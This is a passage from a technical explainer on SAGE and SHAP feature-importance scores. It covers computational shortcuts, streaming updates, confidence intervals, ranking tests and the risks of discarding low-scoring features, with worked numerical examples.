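With marginal removal, the calculation compares the case with one background row at a time. A coalition takes some feature values from the case and the rest from the background row, and this mixture ends up in one leaf of each tree. Suppose a leaf predicts 800 euros for flats of more than 70 square metres within 4 kilometres of the centre. The case is a flat of 80 square metres, 5 kilometres from the centre, and the background flat has 60 square metres and is 3 kilometres from the centre. The mixture reaches this leaf only if it has the area of the case and the distance of the background flat. If area joins the coalition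 first, the mixture enters the leaf, which adds 800, and adding distance then moves it out, which subtracts 800. If distance joins first, the mixture never reaches the leaf. Averaged over the two orders, this leaf contributes 400 to the SHAP value of area and −400 to that of distance.

In general, suppose a leaf with prediction $w$ requires $a$ particular features from the case and $b$ others from the background row. Each of the $a$ features gets

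$$w\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!},$$

and each of the $b$ features gets

$$-w\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}.$$

Adding these contributions over all leaves and trees, then averaging over the background rows, gives the exact SHAP values for that background sample. The number of calculations grows with the number of leaves rather than with $2^d$. For 500 trees with 32 leaves each, 100 background rows and 1,000 cases, the method needs at most 1.6 billion leaf calculations. With the same 500 trees, the SAGE run with 102 million evaluations would require 51 billion tree evaluations.

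The shortcut relies on the prediction being a sum over leaves. SAGE uses the loss of an averaged prediction, which isn't such a sum, so the shortcut does not directly apply. Mean absolute SHAP is therefore often faster to compute than SAGE for tree models. It is faster still for a linear model with marginal removal, since each SHAP value is just $\beta_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$.

### Regression on sampled coalitions

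The Python package sage, which Covert maintains, also offers an estimator based on the least-squares description of SAGE. It draws coalitions with probability proportional to the weight $\mu(S)$, estimates the predictive power of each, and regresses these values on indicators of which features are present. Each coalition contributes to the estimates of all the scores, whereas each step of the permutation algorithm contributes to only one. However, Fan and colleagues note that the regression can lack a unique solution if too few coalitions are drawn.

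*xplainfi* compares software on simulated data with 5, 10 and 20 features. The regression estimator became faster as the number of features grew, probably because it converged sooner. Its scores agreed with those of the permutation estimators on simulated correlated data but showed a different pattern on bike-rental data.

Fan and colleagues propose a faster version of SAGE, which solves a small regression for each batch of coalitions, links it to the previous estimate through a momentum term, and adds a penalty to stabilise the solution. On four datasets with 12 to 20 features, the original algorithm took 22 to 171 seconds, and the more stable variant of the new method took 5 to 37 seconds, or 65–85% less time. The two methods' scores had correlations between 0.95 and 0.997.

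Some of that saving may come from lower accuracy. The stopping rule divides the variance of the successive estimates by their number. This is appropriate for an average of independent estimates, but the algorithm returns only the latest one. The results on hospital records with 56 features are also less reassuring than the correlations, because SAGE's top ten features included only three of the new method's top ten and only four of the stable variant's. An emergency physician found the new rankings clinically plausible, but that doesn't show that they match the SAGE values.

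### Skipping coalitions

Some evaluations are unnecessary because their result is known in advance. If the model is the best possible one, removal is conditional, and the loss is squared error or cross-entropy, a feature adds nothing to a coalition that already contains all the feature's information about the outcome. In the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$, for example, only the feature in the coalition closest to $Y$ affects the loss, so 39% of the contributions over all orders are 0.

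Luther and colleagues find such cases by learning a graph of the dependencies in the data. Before each step of the permutation algorithm, they check whether the graph implies that the new feature is independent of the outcome given the features already present. If so, they record a contribution of 0 and skip the evaluation. On simulated data with up to 100 variables, learning the graph took less than 40 seconds, and SAGE's running time fell by about the share of contributions they skipped. The learned graphs almost never implied a false independence.

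For the 12-feature model that took 12 hours, the graph took 0.035 seconds to learn and would have allowed 38% of the contributions to be skipped. Most scores hardly changed, but education's score fell by about a third.

The shortcut assumes that the model is nearly optimal, so it is unsuitable for finding the model's faults. If an overfitted model relies on an irrelevant feature, SAGE gives that feature a negative score, but the shortcut replaces the harmful contributions with zeros.

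### Scores for data streams

Some models learn continuously, for example from sensor readings, and a SAGE value computed last month may not describe the current model. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2023), in *iSAGE*, adapt the permutation algorithm to this setting. Each new labelled example triggers one pass through a random order of the features, and the resulting credit $\Delta_t(i)$ updates the score:

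$$\hat\phi_t(i) = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\phi_{t-1}(i) + \alpha\,\Delta_t(i).$$

A small $\alpha$ gives steadier scores that react more slowly. In a stable stream, $\alpha = 0.01$ gives about the same variance as averaging the last 200 credits. The background rows also have to stay current. For marginal removal, iSAGE stores a fixed number of rows and replaces a random one whenever a new example arrives. With 100 stored rows, half of the rows held at any given time are replaced after about 69 more examples.

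Muschalik and colleagues tested iSAGE on a stream of Australian electricity prices. One feature, the price in the state of Victoria, had no values for roughly the first 20,000 examples. The iSAGE scores showed how the model's reliance on its features changed when those values appeared, which a plot of performance alone would not have shown. An incremental version of permutation importance also detected the change. In a second test, a neural network learned to reconstruct pressure-sensor readings from a simulated water network, and iSAGE divided the reconstruction error among the sensors. When a sensor failed, the scores made it easy to identify.

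Neither experiment had known correct scores, so Muschalik and colleagues also built streams that switched abruptly between models with precomputed SAGE values. They compared iSAGE with recomputing SAGE over a sliding window of 1,000 examples, using the same number of model evaluations for both. When switches were frequent, the mean squared error was 0.038 for iSAGE and 0.462 for the window. When switches were rare, it was 0.013 for iSAGE and 0.080 for the window. The window was still much less accurate with 20 times as many evaluations. After a switch, it still contained old examples that the new model classified wrongly. In some runs, however, it reached the new values sooner than iSAGE. On data that do not change, iSAGE has a higher variance than ordinary SAGE because it gives less weight to older examples.

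### Grouping features

An analyst can treat a group of features as one player, adding or removing them together. Dividing the 784 pixels of a digit image into 49 blocks of 16 reduces the number of model evaluations in a pass with 128 background rows from about 100,000 to 6,272. The scores may also converge in fewer passes, since there are fewer coalitions. A biologist studying thousands of genes could group those in the same pathway.

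For text, each group of features must mean the same thing in every document. Word positions don't work as groups, because the tenth word of one review doesn't correspond to the tenth word of another. An analyst can instead group word counts by topic, or separate a review's title from its body.

Grouping features can also change the scores of features outside the group. Suppose three independent features contribute only through a three-way interaction that explains a variance of 1. Scored separately, each gets 1/3. If the first two are grouped, the group gets 1/2 and the third feature also gets 1/2, even though its role in the model hasn't changed. The total is still 1, but its division depends on the grouping, so an analyst should choose groups for their meaning before looking at the scores.

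### Software and defaults

| Package | Language | Relevant scores |
|---|---|---|
| sage | Python | Marginal SAGE, and conditional SAGE with a surrogate model |
| fippy | Python | Marginal and conditional SAGE, permutation importance |
| iXAI | Python | iSAGE |
| shap | Python | SHAP values, loss SHAP for trees, mean absolute SHAP |
| xplainfi | R | Marginal and conditional SAGE, permutation importance, LOCO |
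| vimp | R | LOCO, and Shapley values from refitted models |

By default, the sage package detects convergence and reports confidence intervals. If the user supplies no outcomes, it computes Shapley effects instead of SAGE values. According to Gnasso, recent releases of TreeSHAP use marginal removal by default. The vimp package trains a new model for each sampled coalition, so its running time depends mainly on how long training takes.

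By default, xplainfi's *Shapley Additive Global Importance (SAGE) Base Class* uses 10 random feature orders and averages out missing features over 100 samples. The package applies each order to the whole test set, so 20 features and 1,000 test rows require about 20 million model evaluations. It stops early if the largest standard error falls below 1% of the range of the scores, but only after at least 10 orders, so early stopping cannot shorten a default run.

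Ten orders can be too few when features interact. In the XOR game, each order assigns the whole bit to the feature that comes second. After ten orders, a score of 0.5 bits therefore has a standard error of 0.16, regardless of the number of test rows. The benchmark of importance scores in *xplainfi* used a limit of 100 orders, which would reduce this standard error to 0.05.

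## How certain are the scores?

Repeating a SAGE analysis from the beginning would give somewhat different scores because the software would sample different feature orders and background rows, the test set would contain different cases, and a model trained on new data would make different predictions.

| Source of error | What reduces it | Do SAGE's built-in intervals include it? |
|---|---|---|
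| Random feature orders | More passes | Yes |
| Few background rows | More background rows | No |
| Finite test set | More labelled examples | Only while each pass uses a new example |
| Training | More training data, or an ensemble of models | No |

Whether the last row counts as error depends on the target. *xplainfi* distinguishes three targets: a feature's importance to one fixed model, to a learning algorithm that would produce a different model from each training set, and to the best possible prediction function. Retraining matters only for the last two.

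A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Its coverage is the share of studies in which it does.

### What SAGE's own intervals cover

The sampling algorithm computes a credit for each feature on every pass. The interval for feature $i$ is its average credit over $n$ passes, plus or minus about two standard errors. The standard error is $\sigma_i/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the feature's credits. The algorithm keeps the model and the background rows fixed, so the interval does not account for errors in either.

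The reported standard error can understate the uncertainty that comes from a limited test set. Suppose a feature's credits have a standard deviation of 20,000 squared euros, and half of their variance comes from differences between flats and half from the orders. After 40,000 passes over 500 flats, the reported standard error is 100. But another sample of 500 flats would have a different average loss SHAP, which alone adds a standard error of about 630. The interval is therefore more than six times too narrow for all flats. If the run had used each flat only once, the reported standard error would have been about 890, which correctly includes both sources. Further passes over the same flats lower the reported standard error, but they reduce only the error from the orders and not the error from the test set.

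The R package that *xplainfi* describes applies each order to the whole test set, so the variation between orders reflects even less of the uncertainty from the test set. In an additive model with independent features, every order gives nearly the same average, so the standard error would be close to 0 even with only 50 test rows.

*xplainfi* does not present intervals based on this variation as statistical inference, because their coverage is unclear. Its developers would like to provide more kinds of intervals, but they think too few established techniques and coverage studies exist, and they do not want to give users unvalidated intervals.

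The package offers intervals based on retraining. It splits the data several times, trains a model on one part of each split and computes the scores on the other. The training sets overlap, so the scores vary less than they would across independent datasets. Nadeau and Bengio's correction compensates by multiplying the variance of the scores by $1/k + n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$ instead of $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of splits. With 25 splits that each use 90% of the data for training, this nearly doubles the standard error. According to *xplainfi*, the correction improves coverage but leaves it imperfect, and researchers have evaluated it mainly for permutation importance. Its use with SAGE is therefore experimental.

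### A bias from too few background samples

A small number of background samples causes a systematic error as well as noise. Let $v$ be the exact restricted prediction for one case, and let $\hat v$ be its estimate from $B$ random draws of the missing features. If the model's output has variance $s^2$ over these draws, then under squared loss

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - \hat v)^2\bigr] = (y - v)^2 + \frac{s^2}{B}.$$

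The errors in $\hat v$ average to zero, but squaring them raises the average loss by $s^2$ divided by the number of draws. In the rent model, distance has a variance of 4 and a coefficient of −50, so $s^2 = 10{,}000$ when only distance is missing. The loss is then too high by an average of 500 squared euros with 20 draws and about 20 with 512.

The bias does not cancel when SAGE subtracts one loss from another, because it is larger for small coalitions, which leave more features to average out. In a linear model with independent features, where feature $i$ contributes a variance of $c_i$ to the output, the bias in the SAGE value of feature $i$ is $(c_i - \bar c)/B$ if the average prediction is exact and every other restricted prediction uses $B$ draws. Here $\bar c$ is the mean contribution, so features score slightly too high if they contribute more than the mean and too low if they contribute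 less. With contributions of 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0 and 20 draws, the two irrelevant features score −0.06 on average instead of 0.

Gnasso removes the bias by splitting the draws into two independent batches with averages $\hat v_a$ and $\hat v_b$, and multiplying the two errors instead of squaring one:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - \hat v_a)(y - \hat v_b)\bigr] = (y - v)^2.$$

The equation holds because the errors of the two batches are independent, so their product averages to zero. Gnasso uses $f(x)$ in place of $y$, but the argument is the same.

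Suppose the full prediction for a flat is 750 euros and the exact restricted prediction without distance is 800, so the squared difference is 2,500. With 20 draws, the ordinary estimate averages 3,000, while multiplying the differences estimated from two separate batches of 10 gives 2,500 on average. A single product can be negative, but if the errors are normal, the standard deviation rises only from about 2,350 to 2,450.

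### Intervals for Shapley effects

Gnasso uses this correction to build confidence intervals for Shapley effects under conditional removal. Shapley effects are calculated without the outcome, so a model with no predictive power can have large scores and narrow intervals.

The method divides the rows into three folds. For each fold, it fits a copula to the other two and draws missing features from that copula. It computes every feature's credit for every row, averaged over 30 orders with 20 draws per coalition. A feature's score is its average credit over all rows, and its standard error is the standard deviation of these credits divided by $\sqrt n$.

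The estimated copula also introduces error, but a small mistake in it has little effect because, by the earlier decomposition of squared error, an imperfect restricted prediction adds only the square of its error to the loss. If the error in $\hat v$ shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, its square shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$, the rate at which the interval narrows. Gnasso assumes that the copula estimate is this accurate. The theory also requires continuous features whose density stays above a positive constant on a bounded region. This excludes categorical features and, strictly speaking, the normal features in Gnasso's simulations.

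The first simulation used the function $2x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ with five independent normal features and 500 rows. Over 100 datasets, the 95% intervals contained the true value between 91% and 96% of the time. In a second simulation, a test at the 5% level detected a coefficient of 0.25 in 99% of datasets and wrongly rejected a coefficient of 0 in 5%.

Coverage was much worse for correlated features, falling to 0.73 for $X_1$ and 0.68 for $X_2$ when their correlation was 0.9. In a separate run, coverage for $X_1$ fell as the data grew, from 0.76 with 500 rows to 0.62 with 1,000 and 0.46 with 2,000. The reported standard error fell from 0.29 to 0.15, but the actual spread of the estimates hardly changed.

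Gnasso attributes this to the difficulty of estimating conditional distributions for nearly collinear features. The random orders are a simpler explanation. $X_1$ explains a variance of 8.41 if it is added before $X_2$ and 0.76 if it is added after, so its score from a single order has a standard deviation of 3.8. The published formula suggests that all rows in a fold share the same 30 orders. In that case the three folds use only 90 orders, which leaves an error of $3.8/\sqrt{90} = 0.40$ however many rows there are. Combined with the reported standard errors, this gives predicted spreads of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.43 for the three sample sizes. The observed spreads were 0.51, 0.46 and 0.46.

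If this explanation is right, drawing new orders for every row would largely solve the problem. Gnasso mentions that the error from the orders becomes negligible when there are at least about as many orders as rows. But the tests that varied the number of orders used only a linear function of independent features, for which the order makes no difference.

If the assumed kind of copula is wrong, the interval narrows around the wrong value as the data grow. In Gnasso's simulation of this case, coverage was 0.80 and 0.88 for the two dependent features. Gnasso also proves an upper limit on the resulting bias, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true copula and the closest copula of the assumed kind. The limit is too loose to be much use. For a model with outputs between −1 and 1, no score can exceed 1, but the limit falls below 1 only if the divergence is less than about 0.002.

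On real data, the intervals can show which differences in a ranking are uncertain. Gnasso applied the method to a boosted-tree model of Californian house prices. Latitude scored 1.70 billion squared dollars and longitude 1.66 billion, with standard errors of 0.10 and 0.07 billion, so their order could easily be due to chance. All eight features scored significantly above zero, but under conditional removal a feature can do so merely because it is correlated with another.

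### Intervals for averaged SHAP values

Whitehouse and colleagues construct confidence intervals for mean absolute and mean squared SHAP under marginal removal. They define both scores for the best possible prediction, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, so errors in the trained model become errors in the estimated scores.

The obvious method, training a model and averaging its squared SHAP values, can give a biased score. If the model shrinks every effect by 10%, as a regularised model might, each SHAP value is 0.9 times its true value, and mean squared SHAP is 0.81 times its true value, or 19% too low. A model's error usually shrinks more slowly than $n^{-1/2}$, so the confidence interval narrows faster than the bias disappears and, with enough data, will almost always miss the true value.

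Whitehouse and colleagues add two correction terms, using pairs of cases $(X, Y)$ and $(X', Y')$:

$$\hat\phi(X)^2 + 2\hat\phi(X)\bigl[\psi(X, X') - \hat\phi(X)\bigr] + \alpha(X')\bigl[Y' - \hat f(X')\bigr].$$

Here $\hat\phi$ is the estimated SHAP value and $\psi(X, X')$ is the model's SHAP value when $X'$ is the only background row. The first correction removes errors in calculating SHAP values from the model. The second uses observed outcomes to correct the model itself, with a weight $\alpha$ that depends on the feature and on how the features are correlated.

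For an additive model with independent features, $\alpha$ is $2\hat\phi$. In the example, the last term adds $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$ times the true value, which raises the estimate from 0.81 to 0.99 times the true value. The 10% error in the model now causes a 1% error in the estimate.

If $\hat\phi$ also contains the trained model's exact SHAP values, the first correction averages to zero, and the corrected average equals the model's SAGE value under squared loss. For additive models with independent features, SAGE therefore already includes the correction that mean squared SHAP needs to estimate a feature's importance to the best possible prediction.

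When features are correlated, the weight $\alpha$ also depends on how likely each combination of values is in the real data compared with how likely it would be if the features were independent. The method therefore requires that every combination marginal removal creates be possible in reality, so it does not apply if one feature is an exact copy of another.

Mean absolute SHAP is harder because the absolute value has a kink at zero. The correction multiplies the error in a SHAP value by the slope of the function being averaged. The slope of the square is $2\phi$, which changes smoothly, but the slope of the absolute value jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so a tiny error in a SHAP value near zero can reverse the correction. SHAP values near zero are common because a feature may be irrelevant for many cases.

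Whitehouse and colleagues therefore replace $|\phi|$ by a smooth function,

$$|\phi|\tanh(\beta|\phi|),$$

which is close to $|\phi|$ except near zero. If SHAP values are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and $\beta = 10$, the smoothing lowers the average by only about 0.4%. A larger $\beta$ reduces this bias but makes the function bend more sharply, which increases the effect of estimation errors.

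The solution is to increase $\beta$ with the sample size, but not too quickly. If the absolute SHAP values have a bounded density near zero, $\beta$ must grow faster than $n^{1/4}$ to make the smoothing bias negligible. The error in the estimated SHAP values must then shrink faster than about $n^{-3/8}$, whereas $n^{-1/4}$ is enough for mean squared SHAP. Intervals for mean absolute SHAP, the more popular score, therefore require a more accurate model.

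If a feature is completely irrelevant, the estimated standard error of either score tends to zero and the normal approximation fails. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest setting a minimum variance, which makes the interval wider than necessary but keeps it valid.

Their simulations test how much a related correction helps a neural network learn one feature's SHAP values. They used five correlated features and trained on 500 to 20,000 rows. With the correction and all the data in both training stages, the mean squared error fell from 0.68 at the smallest sample size to 0.14 at the largest. Without the correction and with half the data for each stage, it fell from 1.75 to 0.29. The correction consistently helped, but these figures also reflect the benefit of using all the data. The simulations do not measure the intervals' coverage, so the evidence for the intervals is theoretical.

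### Refitting the model for each coalition

Williamson and Feng (2020) estimate a Shapley value for the population instead of for one model. As Whitehouse and colleagues describe it, a coalition's payoff is the best predictive performance that any function of its features can achieve, measured for example by $R^2$ or classification accuracy. With $R^2$, the payoff is universal predictive power divided by the variance of the outcome.

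The method trains a new model for each sampled coalition, and *xplainfi* explains that it then obtains the Shapley values by regression, as KernelSHAP does. The R package vimp, which implements it, can combine several learning algorithms to approximate the best possible model and provides confidence intervals and tests. (Gnasso's description of the method as closely tied to marginal removal does not fit this procedure, since refitting needs no replacement values.)

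Refitting lets us treat the model's error as small. The best possible model minimises the risk, so under squared loss a prediction error of size $e$ raises the risk by only $e^2$. If $e$ shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, this extra risk becomes negligible compared with the width of the interval. In 2023, Williamson and three co-authors relied on this condition in a more general theory of refitted scores.

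*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* argues that flexible models rarely meet this requirement, citing results that the error of large neural networks typically shrinks more slowly than $n^{-1/(d+2)}$. With ten features, halving the error would then take more than 4,096 times as much data, compared with 16 times at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$. The main source of error in the scores would then be the model's excess risk rather than the finite test set.

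### Combine the models or average their scores?

To reduce the error from training, an analyst can train several models and either average their scores or explain a combined model that averages their predictions. The two options give different results because a loss is not a linear function of the predictions.

Suppose $Y = X_1$, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent standard normal variables, so $X_2$ is irrelevant. One fitted model is $x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and another is $x_1 - 0.5x_2$. $X_2$ has a SAGE value of −0.25 in each, so averaging the scores also gives −0.25. Averaging the predictions instead gives the model $x_1$, in which $X_2$ correctly gets 0. Similarly, the mean absolute SHAP value of $X_2$ averages 0.40 across the separate models and is 0 in the combined model.

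*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* proves that, for convex losses, the combined model's excess risk is never higher than the average excess risk of its members. For LOCO with squared loss, it also derives how much the error in the score shrinks. If $m$ models have errors with correlation $\rho$, combining them multiplies the error by

$$\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{m},$$

apart from the error due to the test set. For ten models with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55. The formula applies to the part of the error that varies between models. If every model misses the same interaction, combining them doesn't help.

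The experiments used three standard test functions with 20 features and as much noise as signal. The researchers trained neural networks and decision trees on random resamples of the data, then compared their scores with those of models trained on 100,000 rows. Over 100 repetitions, combining the models gave more accurate LOCO and SAGE values than averaging the scores, and it generally separated relevant from irrelevant features better. For neural networks, averaging the scores sometimes gave lower variance but always left a large bias. Combining the models also made the rankings more consistent across different parts of the data.

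Permutation importance hardly benefited, because it applies the same model to the original and the shuffled data. The excess risk therefore cancels, leaving only a smaller effect of the model's error.

The researchers also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank health study. Ten boosted-tree models had an average $R^2$ of 0.54, compared with 0.62 for their combination. Averaging the ten models' SAGE values gave more variable results than computing SAGE for the combined model, and a lower score for IGFBP-1, a protein with a known link to insulin and fat mass. The true scores are unknown in these data, so the simulations provide stronger evidence.

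These results favour combining models when the target is the best possible prediction. Averaging the scores is still appropriate for describing what a learning algorithm typically does. In the example with $X_2$, both models rely on an irrelevant feature, and the average of −0.25 correctly reflects this. Neither method is appropriate for analysing one model already in use.

### Is the ranking reliable?

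Readers often care more about the order of the features than their exact scores, but comparing confidence intervals by eye is a poor way to check that order. Suppose two features score 0.50 and 0.40, each with a standard error of 0.03. Their 95% intervals overlap, but if the estimates are independent, the difference of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.042 and a two-sided p-value of 0.02.

With many features, the top one may also have ranked first by luck, because choosing the highest score favours features whose scores were overestimated. One remedy is to test every pair and correct for the number of tests. Twenty features form 190 pairs, so a simple Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0003 for each. Goldwasser and Hooker use a more powerful test that accounts for the selection. It calculates how likely a lead at least this large would be, given that the feature ranked first,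 if another feature were at least as important. For two features with equal standard errors, this gives the ordinary two-sided p-value.

To verify a ranking, the procedure first compares the top feature with every lower-ranked feature. If every comparison is significant at the 5% level, it compares the second feature with those below it, and so on until a test fails. The probability that all the verified ranks are correct is at least 95%. A variant checks only whether the right features are in the top $K$, by comparing each feature in the top $K$ with every feature outside it.

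The theory assumes that the scores are independent, normally distributed and unbiased. SAGE estimates from the same passes are not independent, since each pass divides a fixed gain among the features. In the XOR game, whenever one feature gets the bit, the other gets nothing, so their scores have a correlation of −1. If the scores of 0.50 and 0.40 had this correlation, the standard error of their difference would be 0.06 and the p-value about 0.10. Goldwasser and Hooker found their procedures valid and somewhat conservative in experiments on SHAP and LIME. An analyst using SAGE can avoid assuming that the scores are independent by calculating the difference in credit for each pass and testing the average difference.

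Another mistake is to keep sampling until the ranking becomes statistically significant, because each additional test adds another chance of a false positive. Goldwasser and Hooker avoid this by adapting the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for testing data as they arrive. Their algorithm samples until it has verified the top $K$ features, while keeping the chance of error below a chosen level.

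These tests treat the model as fixed, so even a verified ranking may change after retraining. More passes can determine the order of two features in one neural network, but a network trained from another random seed may rank them in the opposite order.

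## Can low-scoring features be discarded?

Every feature takes work to collect, check and maintain, so analysts often delete those at the bottom of an importance ranking. They may be assuming either that the present model ignores the feature, so changing its value would not change any prediction, or that a model retrained without the feature would predict just as well. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen point out that SAGE does not test the second assumption directly, because it keeps the fitted model instead of training new ones on smaller sets of features. The same is true of SHAP.

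The two claims can have different answers, and a low score can mislead about either.

| Feature | Does the model use it? | Would a well-fitted new model miss it? | Mean absolute SHAP | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ in a linear regression fitted to $X_1X_2 + X_3$ | No | Yes, if it can learn products | 0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant feature with a fitted coefficient of 0.5 | Yes | No | 0.40 | −0.25 |
| Feature with a true coefficient of 1 and a fitted one of 2 | Yes | Yes | 1.60 | 0 |
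| One of two exact copies in the model $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | Yes | No | 0.40 | 0.5 |

In the third row, a better model could use the feature to explain a variance of 1. An analyst who deleted the feature because of its SAGE value would lose the chance to explain that variance. The remedy is to correct the coefficient.

### A score of zero for a feature the model uses

*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) examines the first claim for SHAP with marginal removal. It treats a feature as safe to discard if any two real cases that agree on all other features get the same prediction. A mean absolute SHAP value of 0 does not guarantee this. In the paper's counterexample, the two features always lie on a ring and the function clearly varies with the first feature, yet that feature's SHAP value is 0 at every point of the ring.

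A ring of four points is enough to show how this works. Let $(x_1, x_2)$ be $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$, all equally likely, and let the model be

$$f(x) = x_1(1 - 4x_2^2).$$

On all four points, $f(x) = x_1$, so only the first feature is needed. At the point $(1,0)$, if the first feature joins first, marginal removal draws $x_2$ from all its values. Half of the draws give 0, where the model predicts 1, and half give 1 or −1, where it predicts −3. The average is −1, so the first feature lowers the prediction from 0 to −1. If it joins second, it raises the prediction from 0 to 1. Its SHAP value is the average of −1 and 1, which is 0. By symmetry, the value at $(-1,0)$ is also 0. At the other two points, the first feature doesn't change the prediction, so its value is 0 there too.

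The first feature therefore has a mean absolute SHAP of 0, and the second, which is not needed, has 0.5. Marginal SAGE is no better. With $Y = X_1$ and squared error, it gives the first feature −0.5 and the second 1. This happens because marginal removal creates combinations such as $(1,1)$ that never occur in the data, and the model predicts −3 and 3 at these combinations.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the analyst also checks those combinations. They define the extended support as all combinations of the values that the features take individually, here nine points instead of four. A feature's SHAP value is 0 at every point of the extended support if and only if the function does not depend on the feature there.

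In their proof, Bhattacharjee and colleagues write the SHAP value of feature $i$ as the difference between the average restricted prediction over coalitions with $i$ and the average over coalitions without it. The second average cannot depend on $x_i$, so if the SHAP value is 0 everywhere, the first cannot either. They then show that this averaging is reversible, so only a function that does not depend on $x_i$ could have produced such an average. This step is hard because, with correlated features, the result depends on the order of the averaging operations. They handle it with tools from the theory of Lie algebras, which describe how much the order of operations matters.

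The remedy takes a few lines of code. The analyst shuffles each column of the data separately, computes SHAP values on the shuffled rows, and averages their absolute values. In the four-point example, both features then score 0.5. The first no longer looks useless, but the second still looks useful, so the analyst can use this procedure to justify discarding a feature but not keeping one.

Estimated scores are rarely exactly 0, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove a version of the result for small scores. Suppose the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, and a feature has a mean absolute SHAP of at most $\varepsilon$ on the shuffled distribution. Then some function that does not use the feature approximates the model with a mean squared error of less than $d^2\varepsilon$. A similar bound, with an extra term for sampling error, holds for KernelSHAP, even if its estimates are far from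 the true SHAP values.

The limit is loose. With ten features and a score of 0.01, it equals 1, the largest possible squared difference between two numbers from 0 to 1. It also applies to the shuffled data, where the error can be much smaller than on real data. If ten fair binary features are all copies of each other, only two of the 1,024 possible rows occur in real data, and the mean squared error on real data could be 512 times as large as on shuffled data.

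### Could it happen by accident?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed their examples with a linear program rather than finding them in trained models. This is possible because SHAP values are linear in the values of the function. They divided the plane into a grid, required the first feature's SHAP values to be 0 on the real cells, and maximized the difference between the predictions for two real cells that differ only in that feature. When they required the SHAP values to be 0 on the whole extended support, the program found no counterexample, as the theorem implies.

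This problem requires both dependent features and an interaction, so many models cannot have it. In an additive model, for example, marginal removal gives each feature its effect minus its average effect, which is 0 everywhere only if the effect is constant.

Exact cancellation also requires a specific coefficient. If the 4 in the four-point model becomes $c$, the SHAP value of the first feature at $(1,0)$ becomes $1 - c/4$, which is 0 only for $c = 4$. But partial cancellation is much easier to get, since for any $c$ between 2 and 6 the feature scores less than half of what it would in the plain model $f(x) = x_1$. The training data cannot rule these values out, because every $c$ gives the same predictions on all four real points. SHAP could therefore considerably understate a feature's importance in a flexible model trained on strongly dependent features, without anyone intending it. It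 can also happen by design. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier work by Slack and others that exploited predictions outside the data to make an unfair model look fair.

The harm this does depends on how people use the low scores. In the scientific studies that Bhattacharjee and colleagues collected, most researchers concentrated on the top features and were careful about deleting the others. One study used mean absolute SHAP to pick the 20 most important of 48 medical variables for predicting physiological age, and another picked 4 of 32 variables in wastewater treatment for closer study. Kim and colleagues use the score in the same way, to choose which features to include in an explanatory table. A masked feature in such a study stays in the model, but researchers don't examine it.

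### What a low score does guarantee

Conditional removal never evaluates the model outside the data, and it avoids the ring problem without any shuffling. In the four-point example it gives the first feature a SHAP value of $x_1$ and the second a value of 0. A short calculation shows that this is general. Let $g$ be the model with only feature $i$ averaged out, and let the outputs again lie between 0 and 1. Then

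$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - g(X_{-i}))^2\bigr] \;\le\; d\,\mathbb{E}[f(X)\,\phi_i(X)] \;\le\; \frac{d}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|\phi_i(X)|.$$

The quantity $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\,\phi_i(X)]$ is the Shapley effect of feature $i$, a weighted average of nonnegative contributions. The first inequality holds because the contribution of $i$ when it joins last, which is the left-hand side, has weight $1/d$ in this average. The second holds because SHAP values average to 0 under conditional removal, so replacing $f(X)$ with $f(X) - 1/2$, whose absolute value is at most $1/2$, does not change the expectation.

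The two kinds of removal are equivalent when features are independent, so the same inequality applies to SHAP values on fully shuffled data. There it lowers the limit from $d^2\varepsilon$ to $d\varepsilon/2$. For ten features and a score of 0.01, the limit falls from 1 to 0.05.

SAGE offers a similar guarantee for the second claim, about retraining, if the model is the best possible one and removal is conditional. No contribution is negative, and the contribution a feature makes when added after all the others has weight $1/d$, so losing feature $i$ raises the lowest achievable risk by at most $d$ times its SAGE value. A feature with a value of exactly 0 is therefore safe to drop. But with 20 features, dropping one that has 1% of the total credit could lose as much as 20% of the model's gain. The extreme case is an outcome that depends on the parity of all $d$ features, a larger version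 of XOR. Each feature gets $1/d$ of a bit, but dropping any one loses the whole bit.

The guarantee also covers only one deletion at a time. Suppose ten exact copies of a feature together explain 9 units of variance, and an unrelated feature explains 1. Each copy scores 0.9, so all ten rank below the unrelated feature, and deleting every feature that scores less than 1 removes nine tenths of the variance the model explains.

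Deleting one feature at a time and recomputing the scores avoids that problem but creates another. When eight copies are left, each scores 1.125, and the unrelated feature now ranks lowest even though it has no substitute. Retraining after each deletion would reveal the error, because removing the unrelated feature raises the risk by 1, while removing a copy raises it by 0.

### How well did SAGE predict retrained performance?

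The retraining test by Covert and colleagues bears more directly on the second claim. They correlated summed scores with the performance of newly trained models, using 5,000 random coalitions for each dataset except the handwritten digits, where they used 1,500. The table gives all the correlations, including those for one-alone scores.

| Dataset | Features | SAGE | Permutation | One alone | Leave one out |
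|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 16 | 0.9937 | 0.9918 | 0.9666 | 0.9779 |
| Bike rental | 12 | 0.9815 | 0.9798 | 0.9587 | 0.9651 |
| Credit quality | 20 | 0.9565 | 0.9571 | 0.9542 | 0.2621 |
| Breast cancer | 50 | 0.8611 | 0.8581 | 0.8718 | −0.0371 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 0.4868 | 0.4855 | 0.4865 | −0.4536 |
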